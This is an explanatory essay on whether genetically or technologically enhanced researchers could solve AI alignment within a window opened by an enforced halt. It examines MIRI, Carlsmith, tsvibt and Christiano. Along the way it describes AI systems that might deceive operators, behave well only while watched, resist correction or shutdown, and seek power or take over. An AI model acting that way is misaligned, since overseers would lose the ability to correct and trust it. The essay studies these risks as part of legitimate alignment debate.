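# The argument that enhanced human researchers need only solve AI alignment in time

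## What the argument claims and where it comes from

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue aims its makers would endorse, even when it could overpower them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the Templeton Foundation notes in writing about the book that "AI alignment" is now the more common name. The problem is most severe for superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system or shown how to align one. Before anyone tries to build one, some of the people who worry most about this want to make alignment researchers more intelligent through genetics, medicine, brain implants or the emulation of whole brains on computers. They argue that these researchers would only have to solve alignment in time, not keep up with AI. This is their reply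 to the usual objection that AI improves far faster than people could.

### Why alignment looks hard, and why smarter people might help

Engineers learn mostly from failures. This works well enough for weak AI systems, whose makers can watch them misbehave, change something and try again. But the makers of a system able to overpower them may not get a second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, therefore write of a "first critical try" in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification, argues that someone who merely wants to build a powerful AI gets many tries, because each failure leaves the builder alive and better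 informed. Making a powerful AI safe, on this view, has to be done from theory and foresight, which take brainpower.

Researchers also need to be able to tell whether they have succeeded. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not distinguish feeling close to making gold from knowing how to make it. Chemistry could still develop because the alchemists' mistakes did little harm. On this view, present-day humans are not clever enough for their confidence in an alignment scheme to be good evidence that it works, and asking an AI to do the research runs into the same difficulty. An AI that could solve what the best humans can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody would have a reliable way to check its answer.

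So they look to smarter humans, whom people have some prior reason to trust. They call humans "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter human has much the same brain, emotions and basic social motives as everyone else, and other humans can usually follow that person's reasoning. They hope that researchers somewhat smarter than Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

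### The objection and the reply

One objection to making people somewhat smarter is that machines will surpass them anyway. AI developers can add chips, improve algorithms and train a new model within months. A human brain stays roughly as it is, and even a child with improved genes would need about two decades to become a researcher.

MIRI doesn't dispute the facts behind this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question of If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with a flat no, and compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 and sent out to compete with the Model T. What they dispute is that the race matters. Enhanced researchers, they write in If Anyone Builds It, would "only need to be raised to the level required" to work out how to build superintelligences that are "truly aligned and stable". The people who design a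 crane can't lift what the crane lifts, and nobody thinks this is a problem with cranes. (The comparison does fail in one respect, which turns out to be important: a crane does not design the next crane.)

The reply is easier to state using terms from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. An AI developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. A developer risks disaster when its frontier moves outside its safety range. The outcome therefore depends on how the frontier compares with the safety range, and the researchers' intelligence matters only as a means of extending that range. The objection is instead about how the researchers' intelligence compares with the frontier. Developers can also stay safe by holding the frontier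 back, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. MIRI's version of the argument relies on both extending the safety range and holding back the frontier.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. **Enhanced researchers can exist.** Some method raises people's problem-solving ability well beyond its natural level, and enough of those people take up alignment.
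2. **A window stays open long enough.** The window is the period in which enhanced researchers exist and can work, before anyone builds an unaligned system that humans could not stop.
3. **Their ability suffices.** Alignment is a problem that minds at the level they reach can solve, and they can tell a real solution from a false one.
4. **They can finish the work within the window.** A solution that arrives ten years late is no use.
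5. **What they align stays safe and keeps its successors safe.** A successor is a more capable AI system that an existing system designs, trains or turns itself into.

The argument needs all five steps to hold, which makes it more fragile than the simple reply suggests. Nobody has measured the probabilities, but if each step had, say, an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The consequences of failure also differ between steps. If enhancement proves impossible while a ban on dangerous AI holds, the world has lost some time but can try something else. If the fifth step fails, people may find out only after they have handed over control.

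The fifth step justifies the word "only" in the reply. The reply requires alignment to be a job that somebody can finish, or at least pass on to something that will keep doing it properly. If each new generation of AI needed fresh checking by people who understood it, the researchers would have to keep pace with AI for as long as it improved, and the original objection would be right.

The first step also ends with enhanced people taking up alignment, but they might prefer to build more powerful AI. tsvibt calls this worry valid, but replies that smarter people would more easily see the danger, and that a society which steers its cleverest members into dangerous work has a problem that needs more brainpower to fix. That reply seems somewhat hasty, since people who see a danger may still choose to profit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded. They concede that a team of enhanced researchers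 would raise ordinary incentive problems, and that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They expect those problems to be tractable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement is gradual and the institution around them is well designed.

### Two versions of the argument

People who make this argument can mean two rather different things by "solving alignment", and the five steps weigh differently in each.

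In the direct version, which MIRI has in mind, the researchers align superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to *build* superintelligence rather than *grow* it, as developers grow AI today, through an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, with nobody fully understanding the result. Humans would do the intellectual work up to the end. The hand-off, the point at which they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound, would come only once they had a design they understood.

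In the staged version, the researchers align an earlier and weaker system, which then does the rest. The natural candidate is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, sometimes called an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"). *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that evaluating an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to judge whether a slightly smarter AI is behaving badly and adjust its training accordingly. Once that system is aligned, it can help align a smarter one, and the process can repeat. Barnett offers this as a reason to think alignment may be fairly easy for ordinary people, without enhancement. A supporter of enhancement could use the same mechanism and add that smarter evaluators make the first step more reliable.

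The direct version is harder for the researchers, who have to understand something enormously more capable than themselves before anyone switches it on. It probably needs more time too. The staged version is easier for them but depends more on the fifth step, because an error at any stage may pass to every later one. It is also open to MIRI's objection to having AI do the alignment research. Its defenders would have to reply that enhanced people could check the work where ordinary people can't. That reply is reasonable, since enhancement is supposed to improve people's ability to tell good ideas from bad. How much easier the staged version makes the task depends on whether Barnett is right about evaluation. If recognising a correct solution to alignment takes nearly as much insight as finding one, the staged version saves much less effort than it appears to.

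Carlsmith treats enhanced human labour and automated alignment researchers as separate "waystations", intermediate goals that make the rest of the route easier. He also mentions a combination in the opposite order, in which a narrow "scientist AI" first helps people achieve whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain's workings on a computer). The resulting enhanced researchers would then align stronger AI.

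### How the idea developed

An early statement of the case is Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Dai, a computer engineer, thought that humans were at best barely smart enough to build any superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also smart enough to build a "Friendly" one, as people then called an aligned AI. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up and become researchers. He offered drugs, surgery and brain emulation as alternatives. If the enhancement effort went wrong, he thought, human values would probably still have some influence on the future.

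Yudkowsky was then on the other side. In the comments, Dai quoted an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky had defended working on Friendly AI first. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans got there first, but he compared enhancing humans to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. If building the 747 is easier, waiting for the bird could be fatal. Dai answered that if enhancement and *unfriendly* AI were about equally hard, and Friendly AI much harder, then work on Friendly AI would draw resources away from the more promising path. Another commenter objected that economic and political forces would produce dangerous AI within a few decades, probably too soon for smarter humans to help. The reply was that Friendly AI must be at least as hard as unfriendly AI, whereas enhancing humans is a separate problem that could turn out to be easier. This is a good point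 about relative odds, but it leaves open whether either path is fast enough. The same thread also contains a sketch of the staged version, in which AIs with an IQ of 100 would help with the theory before anyone builds them at 150, and those would then help design AIs at 180.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the question to a much wider readership. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, which maps the book's reasoning, presents cognitive enhancement as both a way to prepare for superintelligence and a possible source of the danger. Enhancement could enable people to tackle the control problem, but it is also one of the routes by which superintelligence might arrive.

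By 2023 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the order. That March he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In interviews that spring he said a saner planet would shut down AI development and work on making people smarter, though he considered this a desperate gamble. He also explained the idea in an interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

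MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up AI development, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption by about 2003. The hope for enhanced humans does not depend on it, because it relies on motives that people already have. In Soares's judgement, a research programme that MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed by the end of 2020. In January 2024, MIRI officially put policy and communications ahead of research in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should leave it to smarter humans. In another footnote, Soares prefers enhancement to further AI work during a halt because regulators would struggle to recognise when AI had become safe to resume, while enhancement carries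 lower risks and has clearer criteria of success.

Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic about alignment research, and one reader of the update thought ordinary humans might solve alignment within ten years. The reader guessed that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and cited the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest. If that is right, the researchers may not need enhancement, but they would still need enough time and a solution that lasts.

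### A halt comes first

MIRI's version of the argument requires AI companies to stop AI development first, a condition people tend to omit when they repeat it. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that enhanced researchers could solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race, even if early AI tools helped medicine raise people's intelligence well past Einstein's. They write that enhancement might make the problem soluble, provided a large number of researchers had "years or decades" to spend on it. They explicitly reject the idea that such a team could win a race to aligned superintelligence six years from now.

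The halt they have in mind is an enforced international stop, much more than one company's temporary pause. The January 2024 update describes an agreement that lasts until human understanding has changed drastically and people can keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a halt lasting "for a very long time", and MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without a government-led suspension. Carlsmith likewise reads the strategy as a global pause followed by enhanced human labour, and remarks that the second step could take long enough to make the first necessary.

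This condition makes the second of the five steps a claim about politics. MIRI is asking governments to delay AI for long enough, rather than predicting that it will happen to develop slowly. In the January 2024 update, it judged such efforts "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than every other plan it knew. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly cautious about enhancement, which they call a very uncertain prospect and one of several non-AI paths worth funding. Someone who uses their reply without the halt needs another reason to expect enough time, presumably a forecast that dangerous AI is a long way off. Even with a halt, the researchers have only as long as it lasts. tsvibt, summarising Yudkowsky's hope, has him assuming that the world has "unstably delayed" advanced AI. "Unstably" seems right, because a thirty-year halt would have to hold while chips became cheaper and algorithms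 improved.

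## Arguments about how capable the researchers must be

The time researchers gain from a halt helps only if they are capable of solving alignment. The argument that enhanced researchers need not keep pace with AI assumes that a fixed level of ability is enough. That assumption would be false if systems became harder to align as they became more intelligent, because the researchers would then have to keep getting smarter too.

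### Designing a system and supervising it

People often put the objection in terms of IQ, saying that a genetically enhanced person might have an IQ of 200 but could not control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. One critic asked why someone at 200 should be able to control a machine at 400 when someone at 80 could not control one at 200.

Someone who tries to watch a far more intelligent being, guess its plans and block them will probably lose. This worry doesn't depend on the IQ numbers, which mean very little if taken literally. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, of 15 points. On that scale about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more. A score of 2,000 would be about 127 standard deviations above the mean, which no one in any conceivable population would reach.

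Proponents reply that enhanced researchers would design the AI rather than supervise it. Supervising an AI means checking and restraining it while it runs, which pits the supervisor's intelligence against the machine's. The designers would instead choose its goals and how it reasons before anyone switches it on, when it can't yet resist. If they do this well, the system won't try to break free, so nobody will have to outwit it.

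Chess programs show that this is possible at least sometimes. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, points out that the makers of a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves, but the more confident they are in its strength, the surer they can be that it will win. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves or Kasparov's replies, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that its search was aimed at winning and was effective. Anyone who builds a more capable agent must likewise approve the design without knowing what the agent will see, think or do.

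So a less capable mind can have good grounds for trusting a more capable machine, and the "IQ 2,000" objection does not prove impossibility. Deep Blue was an easy case, though. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists three challenges in building a smarter-than-human agent: making it reliably pursue the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making it cooperate while its programmers improve its design. IBM's team met the first for one narrow goal. They did not have to solve the second, because the rules of chess define winning. The third did not arise because a chess computer has neither the means nor any reason to fight its programmers. The agenda predicts, however, that most goals would give a smarter-than-human agent reason to deceive its operators and resist changes.

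### Where the distinction weakens

IBM's programmers could trust Deep Blue because they had written its search procedure themselves. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the AI systems developers train today. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds it plausible that such systems have strange, inhuman motives, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in situations that training did not cover. Developers choose a training process, watch how the resulting system behaves and infer its motives, which is much closer to supervising a system than to approving a design. A clever enough system might also behave well only while it thinks people are watching.

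MIRI's insistence that enhanced researchers should build superintelligence rather than grow it is an answer to this. But it makes the researchers' job bigger, because they would have to work out what a safe system looks like and also replace the only method that has so far produced powerful AI with one that people can understand.

Faults that appear only at full capability are a further difficulty. After Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, IBM's team improved it and won the rematch a year later. tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of reasons why human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, suggests that alignment researchers don't have the chance to fix a system after it fails. On this view, most of the important problems show up only in an actual AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities).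 Experiments on weaker systems reveal little about these problems, so the researchers would need to foresee faults that nobody has observed.

How capable the researchers must be depends on whether new kinds of fault keep appearing as AI systems grow more capable. A design that is sound for a system slightly smarter than people might fail in one that can rewrite itself or find options its designers never imagined. The required ability stays fixed only if some general principle covers all these cases. Mathematics has such principles. For example, a proof that a sorting procedure works covers lists of every length, including lists too long for anyone to read. One advocate of gene editing hopes that sufficiently intelligent researchers will find something similar for alignment, but no one has found it yet.

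How capable the researchers must be also depends on what they are trying to build. Carlsmith distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people could trust to run the future without the AI accepting any correction, from an AI that safely follows instructions. A sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. An instruction-following AI only has to reject the opportunities to go rogue that it actually encounters, so its motives can be odd in many ways without causing a disaster. He compares this kind of AI to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for practical use even though they mislabel specially altered pictures that would fool no human.

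If this is the right target, the ability required could be much lower, perhaps low enough for unenhanced people. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is the better target for now, but expect attempts to hit it to fail as well. In a December 2025 talk, he replied that while there is a familiar argument that small errors in a sovereign's values would ruin the world, he knew of no comparable argument that small errors in an AI's motives would destroy its willingness to accept correction. This is a fair challenge to MIRI, although the lack of such an argument does little to show that the approach is safe. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power.

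### The levels that proponents name

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers would need to be "one or two steps" beyond people like Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They choose Einstein because he arrived at general relativity from very slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. Such researchers would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident or underconfident in new and difficult areas. When they expected to succeed, they would. This standard concerns calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their results, more than cleverness. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how big a step is.

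*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by tsvibt, sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, so around eight such people should be alive today. Seven standard deviations is roughly one in a trillion, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. tsvibt argues that navigating the creation of AGI probably requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim above seven because each further change to the process that creates humans adds risk.

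The number is therefore based on the supply of people, not on any measurement of how hard alignment is. If the best few people alive can't do something, it's reasonable to look for people who are slightly more capable. But that improvement might be too small, or more than necessary.

An IQ of 205 is also well above what someone starting from the average would reach on tsvibt's own figures. He relies on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or about one third. Choosing a genome ten standard deviations up on the score should then raise IQ by around 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Starting from an average genome, the result is an IQ of about 150, a level reached by one person in 2,300. Getting from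 the average to 205 with the same amount of selection would require a correlation of 0.7, which means a score that explains about half the variation. With existing scores, the starting genome would have to be that of someone with an IQ of around 155. tsvibt gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations for editing the brain cells of living adults.

These calculations also assume that genetic variants keep adding to intelligence in the same way far outside the observed range. The gene-editing advocate who hoped for general principles thought that even an IQ of around 300 would probably require changes to other parts of human nature.

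### Why nobody can measure the level

IQ tests can't identify someone seven standard deviations above the mean, because a score ranks a person against a comparison group, and this one would need about a trillion people. The test's makers could extrapolate from a smaller group, but only by assuming that the bell curve keeps its shape where nobody has any data. Even a trustworthy score would measure performance on questions with known answers, whereas the researchers must answer questions that nobody has answered before.

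In his overview, tsvibt calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. His later essay gives reasons to doubt that it is sufficient. He writes that nobody understands the extreme upper end of cognitive performance, and that alignment may depend unusually on traits that IQ tracks less well, such as patience, the humility to look for flaws in one's own ideas, and the ability to stay sane while thinking for years about frightening questions that can't be settled by checking against reality. He compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which states that the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by how much of the job that part makes up. If half of the work depended on the abilities IQ measures and enhancement made that half ten times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster.

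MIRI's standard of calibration looks easier to test. Someone could ask enhanced researchers to state in advance which of their solutions will work, and then count the failures. If they are confident in their solutions to *n* independent problems and none fails, we can say with 95% confidence that their true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 hard problems with no failures.

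This would be a valuable test, and a group that failed it should not work on a superintelligence. Passing it would be weaker evidence, because the examiners could only use problems whose answers somebody can check, such as theorems or the results of experiments. People learn to be well calibrated partly by being corrected on such problems, but alignment is hard largely because the decisive correction comes too late. The examiners would still not know whether good judgement on checkable problems carries over to alignment.

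Greater intelligence might not improve calibration. In the first part of his essay, tsvibt concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes concrete, and that understanding makes abstract dangers concrete. For example, anyone who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a needle just used on an HIV-positive patient, even though the virus is invisible. That is a good reason to expect smarter people to take the danger from AI seriously, but a weaker reason to expect them to doubt a beautiful theory of their own. The possibilities tsvibt lists in the second part include enhanced people becoming overconfident because they are the smartest people around, and a close community of them making the same mistakes together.

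A commenter on that essay argued that existing evidence suggests strategic judgement rises little with intelligence. Millions of people have an IQ above 145 and must by now have heard the warnings about AI, the commenter reasoned, but almost none of them work on the problem. This inference seems hasty, because some of those people may have considered the warnings and disagreed, and others may prefer their own work.

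Yudkowsky instead sets the required level by whether the researchers still expect things to work that sometimes don't. When someone asked him how augmented humans would solve alignment, he replied that once they were past making that mistake, they could do it however they liked. He had some guesses, but said that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

This advice is sensible as a rule for cautious people, since waiting is safer than acting on a solution that only looks right. As a claim about how much ability is enough, it can't be proved wrong, because any group that fails is said to have augmented too little and any group that succeeds to have augmented enough. The prediction that two steps beyond Einstein will be enough could turn out to be false, but it has no content if the answer to every failure is a third step. The advice does imply one observable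 check, whether a group can find the foundations of the subject without help, but passing it would not show that the group's final design was safe. Each further round of enhancement also uses up some of the time available, and with germline enhancement (changing the genes of future children) a round takes a generation.

Another objection to the advice was that no science has developed like this. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived the basics of quantum mechanics, but they did useful work once others had. If alignment is similar, only a handful of founders need the extreme level of ability, and ordinary researchers can do much of the rest. And if overconfidence is the main problem with present-day humans, institutions that reward people for finding faults in each other's plans may reduce it more easily than enhancement would.

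### Whether others could trust enhanced researchers

Enhanced researchers must be willing to act in everyone else's interests as well as capable enough to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" and base their case on how little the researchers would have to change. They argue in If Anyone Builds It that nobody would have to stay sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger. Raising intelligence slowly should also give other people a chance to notice if a researcher's character starts to change.

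The advice to enhance researchers more strongly has a drawback, because a larger enhancement gives more reason to expect them to succeed but less reason to trust them. The plan works only if some level of enhancement is high enough for them to solve alignment and low enough to leave their human motives intact. Seven standard deviations may be such a level, but nobody has ever met a person that capable.

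Some methods also put motives at more risk than others. tsvibt expects the danger of value drift, in which a mind comes to care about different things, to be much higher with whole brain emulation than with the other approaches. The deeper parts of the brain carry much of what people value, and their more varied structure makes them harder to model. Engineers would have to work out by trial and error many details that a normal childhood would otherwise have shaped. Carlsmith counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if it preserves human motives. He adds that giving an AI good motives may be easier in many respects than making an emulation with good motives, because developers work much more actively on shaping an AI's motives.

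Some critics argue that the plan is a worse version of having AI do the alignment research. If people knew how to make sure that much smarter humans stayed on their side, they could use the same knowledge on AIs, and they could inspect, test and retrain an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a human being. Defenders answer that most people behave decently at least partly because they care about others, and a bit more intelligence should not change that, whereas an AI's good behaviour may come from mechanisms that have nothing to do with caring and that produce very different behaviour once the system is smarter. This answer seems right for small enhancements of biological people, but it is much less reassuring about large ones.

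Carlsmith doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they appear. The basic argument for expecting AIs to seek power is that power helps with almost any long-term aim, and that argument applies about as strongly to agents with human-like aims. He thinks people feel comfortable around each other largely because society limits what any individual can do. History does not show that humans routinely refuse to take over when they have the chance and would probably succeed. He concludes that nobody should assume enhanced people would be safe if they had the options that advanced AIs may have.

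How much this matters depends on whether the researchers would have those options. Carlsmith notes that researchers with biological brains can't copy themselves or run at a thousand times normal speed. A few hundred of them in a closely watched institute also have no obvious way to take over the world. That changes once they have a working design for superintelligence, because whoever chooses that system's goals has something very like the option Carlsmith worries about. Their colleagues and governments would struggle to check their work, since the reason for enhancing people was that ordinary people can't tell a sound design from an unsound one. Ordinary humans would then be trying to supervise minds cleverer than their own, which is the situation that the distinction between design and supervision was meant to avoid.

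People are also not especially willing to accept correction. Many proposals for safe AI would have it let its operators shut it down or change its values. Carlsmith observes that humans generally resist both, since for them shutdown means death and changing their values means brainwashing. He finds the idea of any human as an all-powerful dictator unsettling, but he also thinks obedience may not be the only way to be safe. He said in his talk that people can be law-abiding, cooperative and nice without being anyone's butler. This gives MIRI a partial answer. However, law-abiding people live under laws that somebody can enforce, so the safety would come partly from the institution around the researchers and not just from their motives, as MIRI already accepts in calling for well-designed institutions.

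Enforcement might not work as well on enhanced people either. tsvibt suggests that society might be worse at passing on its ethics to people far outside the normal range, and worse at noticing when they were lying or mistaken. He doesn't endorse every worry he lists, but this one is hard to dismiss. He also gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Careful selection would help, but tsvibt thinks giving enhancement only to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. An institute could still choose its staff from enhanced adults who apply, though a very clever applicant may be good at seeming altruistic.

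### What argument alone can settle

This kind of reasoning can refute a claim of impossibility, as the chess example does, and can show that two parts of a plan conflict. But it can't establish how capable the researchers must be, because that depends on how hard alignment is. Carlsmith treats this difficulty as part of a "problem profile" that is set by nature and unknown to everyone. He handles the uncertainty by multiplying the probability of each possible profile by the chance that people would avoid failure if they faced it, then adding up the results.

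Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 30% chance of being fairly easy, a 40% chance of being hard and a 30% chance of being extremely hard. Today's researchers would succeed 80% of the time in the easy case, 10% in the hard case and never in the extreme case, while enhanced researchers would succeed 95%, 60% and 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is then 28% without enhancement and 54% with it. This calculation doesn't assume a fixed level of ability that researchers must reach, and enhancement is well worth having even though it doesn't guarantee success. But if the chance that alignment is extremely hard were 80%, with 15% for hard and 5% for easy, the enhanced researchers would succeed only about 18% of the time.

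People disagree about how capable the researchers must be mostly because they assign different probabilities to how hard alignment is. MIRI thinks the problem is probably too hard for today's researchers, while Carlsmith puts more probability on it being one they might solve. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It* that scientific problems can be too hard for even the best human scientists, and their argument doesn't rule out a problem that is also too hard for people one or two steps more capable.

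## Arguments about whether alignment can be finished and passed on

The argument that enhanced researchers need only solve alignment in time assumes that they can then stop working on it. They can if alignment stays solved, as a theorem stays proved. If alignment is more like keeping a city's water clean, which people know how to do but have to do every day, they can stop only if AI systems can take over the work.

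### What "solved" could mean

Carlsmith gives an unusually explicit definition of solving the alignment problem. People have solved it if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get those agents to do the main useful things they are capable of, and have reached this point without a "loss of control". By that he means that AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended them to have, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. People can also escape disaster without solving the problem. They "avoid" it if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handle" it if they build them but can safely use them only for limited purposes such as mathematics.

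This definition requires less than the word "solved" suggests. The superintelligence doesn't need to share all human values or be safe with unlimited power, and its makers don't need to know how to build a more powerful one. The makers may not be safe for the next few decades either. Carlsmith allows that a developer could solve the problem when someone else's rogue AI is already loose, or when less careful rivals hold most of the power. He chose a low bar because he mainly wants people to get safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next, and he thinks it is a mistake to try to settle the whole future in advance.

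So enhanced researchers could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and still have to keep working. Humans could stop keeping up with AI only if they reached a point after which things would stay safe without them. There are three main candidates for that point.

The most demanding goal for alignment is a superintelligence whose aims stay the same however much it changes itself, which is what MIRI wants enhanced researchers to build. Some people with this goal also want what Carlsmith calls "complete alignment", an AI that fully shares the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection. They fear that small errors in a sovereign AI's values would ruin the world. Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligence must be impossible to contain or correct. He thinks that people can probably limit a superintelligence's options to some extent, that an AI can have firm rules against things like lying,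 and that its makers should not give up the ability to shut it down.

Researchers' work on alignment could also end with an early system that people trust to align its successors. This would most likely be an alignment MVP, an AI that does alignment research as well as top experts. Carlsmith argues that this approach can work whenever aligning a superintelligence directly can, because an alignment MVP is no harder to align than a superintelligence, and researchers who could have finished alone can also finish with its help. It may also work when the direct approach would not. But he accepts that even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough, in which case people would have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or turn to enhanced humans. People may also still need to check an alignment MVP's work after building it, so they finish only at the hand-off, when their checking no longer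 matters.

The least demanding finish line is a limited system that only ends the immediate danger, for example by helping governments find and stop anyone building an unaligned superintelligence. It needn't design successors or understand human values in depth. The rest of alignment would still be unsolved, but people would have time to work on it. Carlsmith warns that some ways of stabilising the situation involve a frightening amount of top-down control. This finish line also adds little to MIRI's plan, because an enforced halt would already have given people that time. It matters more to people who don't expect governments to agree on a halt.

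### How small risks add up

With either of the first two finish lines, alignment has to persist through a long series of changes. If researchers align a first system and it designs a more capable second one, the first system must aim to make its successor aligned, know how to do so, and detect whether it has failed. Like today's researchers, an aligned system might have the right aim but lack the knowledge to achieve it or the ability to detect failure. The second system then has to do the same for a third, and at some point humans can no longer check the work.

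If each generation keeps its alignment with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* generations all keep it is *pⁿ*. Even if *p* is only slightly below 1, the chance that at least one generation loses it becomes large when *n* is large enough.

| Chance that each generation stays aligned | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
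| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The same calculation would apply to whole brain emulations that improved themselves. In an online discussion of this problem, one participant imagined a mind that modifies itself a billion times. To have a 95% chance of keeping its values throughout, it would need a chance of error of at most about one in 20 billion at each modification. The participant doubted that ordinary human reasoning could ever provide that much confidence.

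This calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong, including that the generations are independent. If a method of alignment has a 90% chance of working for every generation and a 10% chance of being broken from the start, then any given generation has a 90% chance of being aligned, and so does the whole series of 50. If the generations were independent, the figure for the series would be about 0.5%. When nearly all of the risk is shared like this, whether the first system is aligned almost entirely determines whether the later ones are, as the argument for enhanced researchers requires.

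The risk might also shrink as the systems get better at alignment. If the first step has a 5% chance of failure and each later step has half the risk of the one before, the chance that alignment survives forever is about 90%. But the risk has to shrink fast enough. If it is 5% at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of that 5% at the third, and so on, the chance of survival is still about 69% after a thousand steps but eventually falls towards zero. The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the sum of all the risks is finite.

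The arithmetic does not imply that an aligned system must build a successor. Carlsmith expects a good system to tell people if it can't make the next generation safe. They could then stop, though whether they would depends partly on competition.

### Whether errors correct themselves

The calculation also treats each generation as either aligned or not. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that small errors need not build up, because an AI that is roughly right could help correct itself. An AI is "corrigible" if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

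Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if an AI has a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible AI prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that many different starting points lead to the same good outcome, forming what he calls a "basin of attraction". He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

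In a simple model of self-correction, each new generation adds one unit of error. Without any correction, the total after 50 generations is 50 units. If each generation also removes a fifth of the error it inherits, the total never goes above five units. An AI that stays corrigible up to an error of ten units would then be safe from gradual drift, but not from a single large mistake. If each generation has a one in a thousand chance of making such a mistake, the chance of getting through 50 generations without one is again 95%. Self-correction therefore removes a large part of the problem, but *pⁿ* still applies to the mistakes it can't repair.

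Christiano makes most of these assumptions explicit. The AI must care about what its overseer currently wants, including the ability to correct it. He thinks that if the AI accepts correction only because this serves long-term values it happens to share with the overseer, a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries. He argues that an AI should find it easy to predict that people don't want it to lie to them or resist being switched off, and that this should get easier as AI gets smarter. But he sets aside the danger that a trained system behaves differently in situations unlike its training. He calls his argument informal and doesn't expect it to convince everyone.

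Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) criticizes the part that Christiano set aside. An AI that wants to please its developers may not know that it would stop wanting this after a lot of thought. Gillen compares it to a person whose habits look good to parents and teachers, but who drops some of them after examining them carefully. Such a person couldn't have warned anyone beforehand. An AI asked about its future motives would be guessing, much as its developers are. This is a serious objection, because an honest and willing system could still fail to report the fault that matters.

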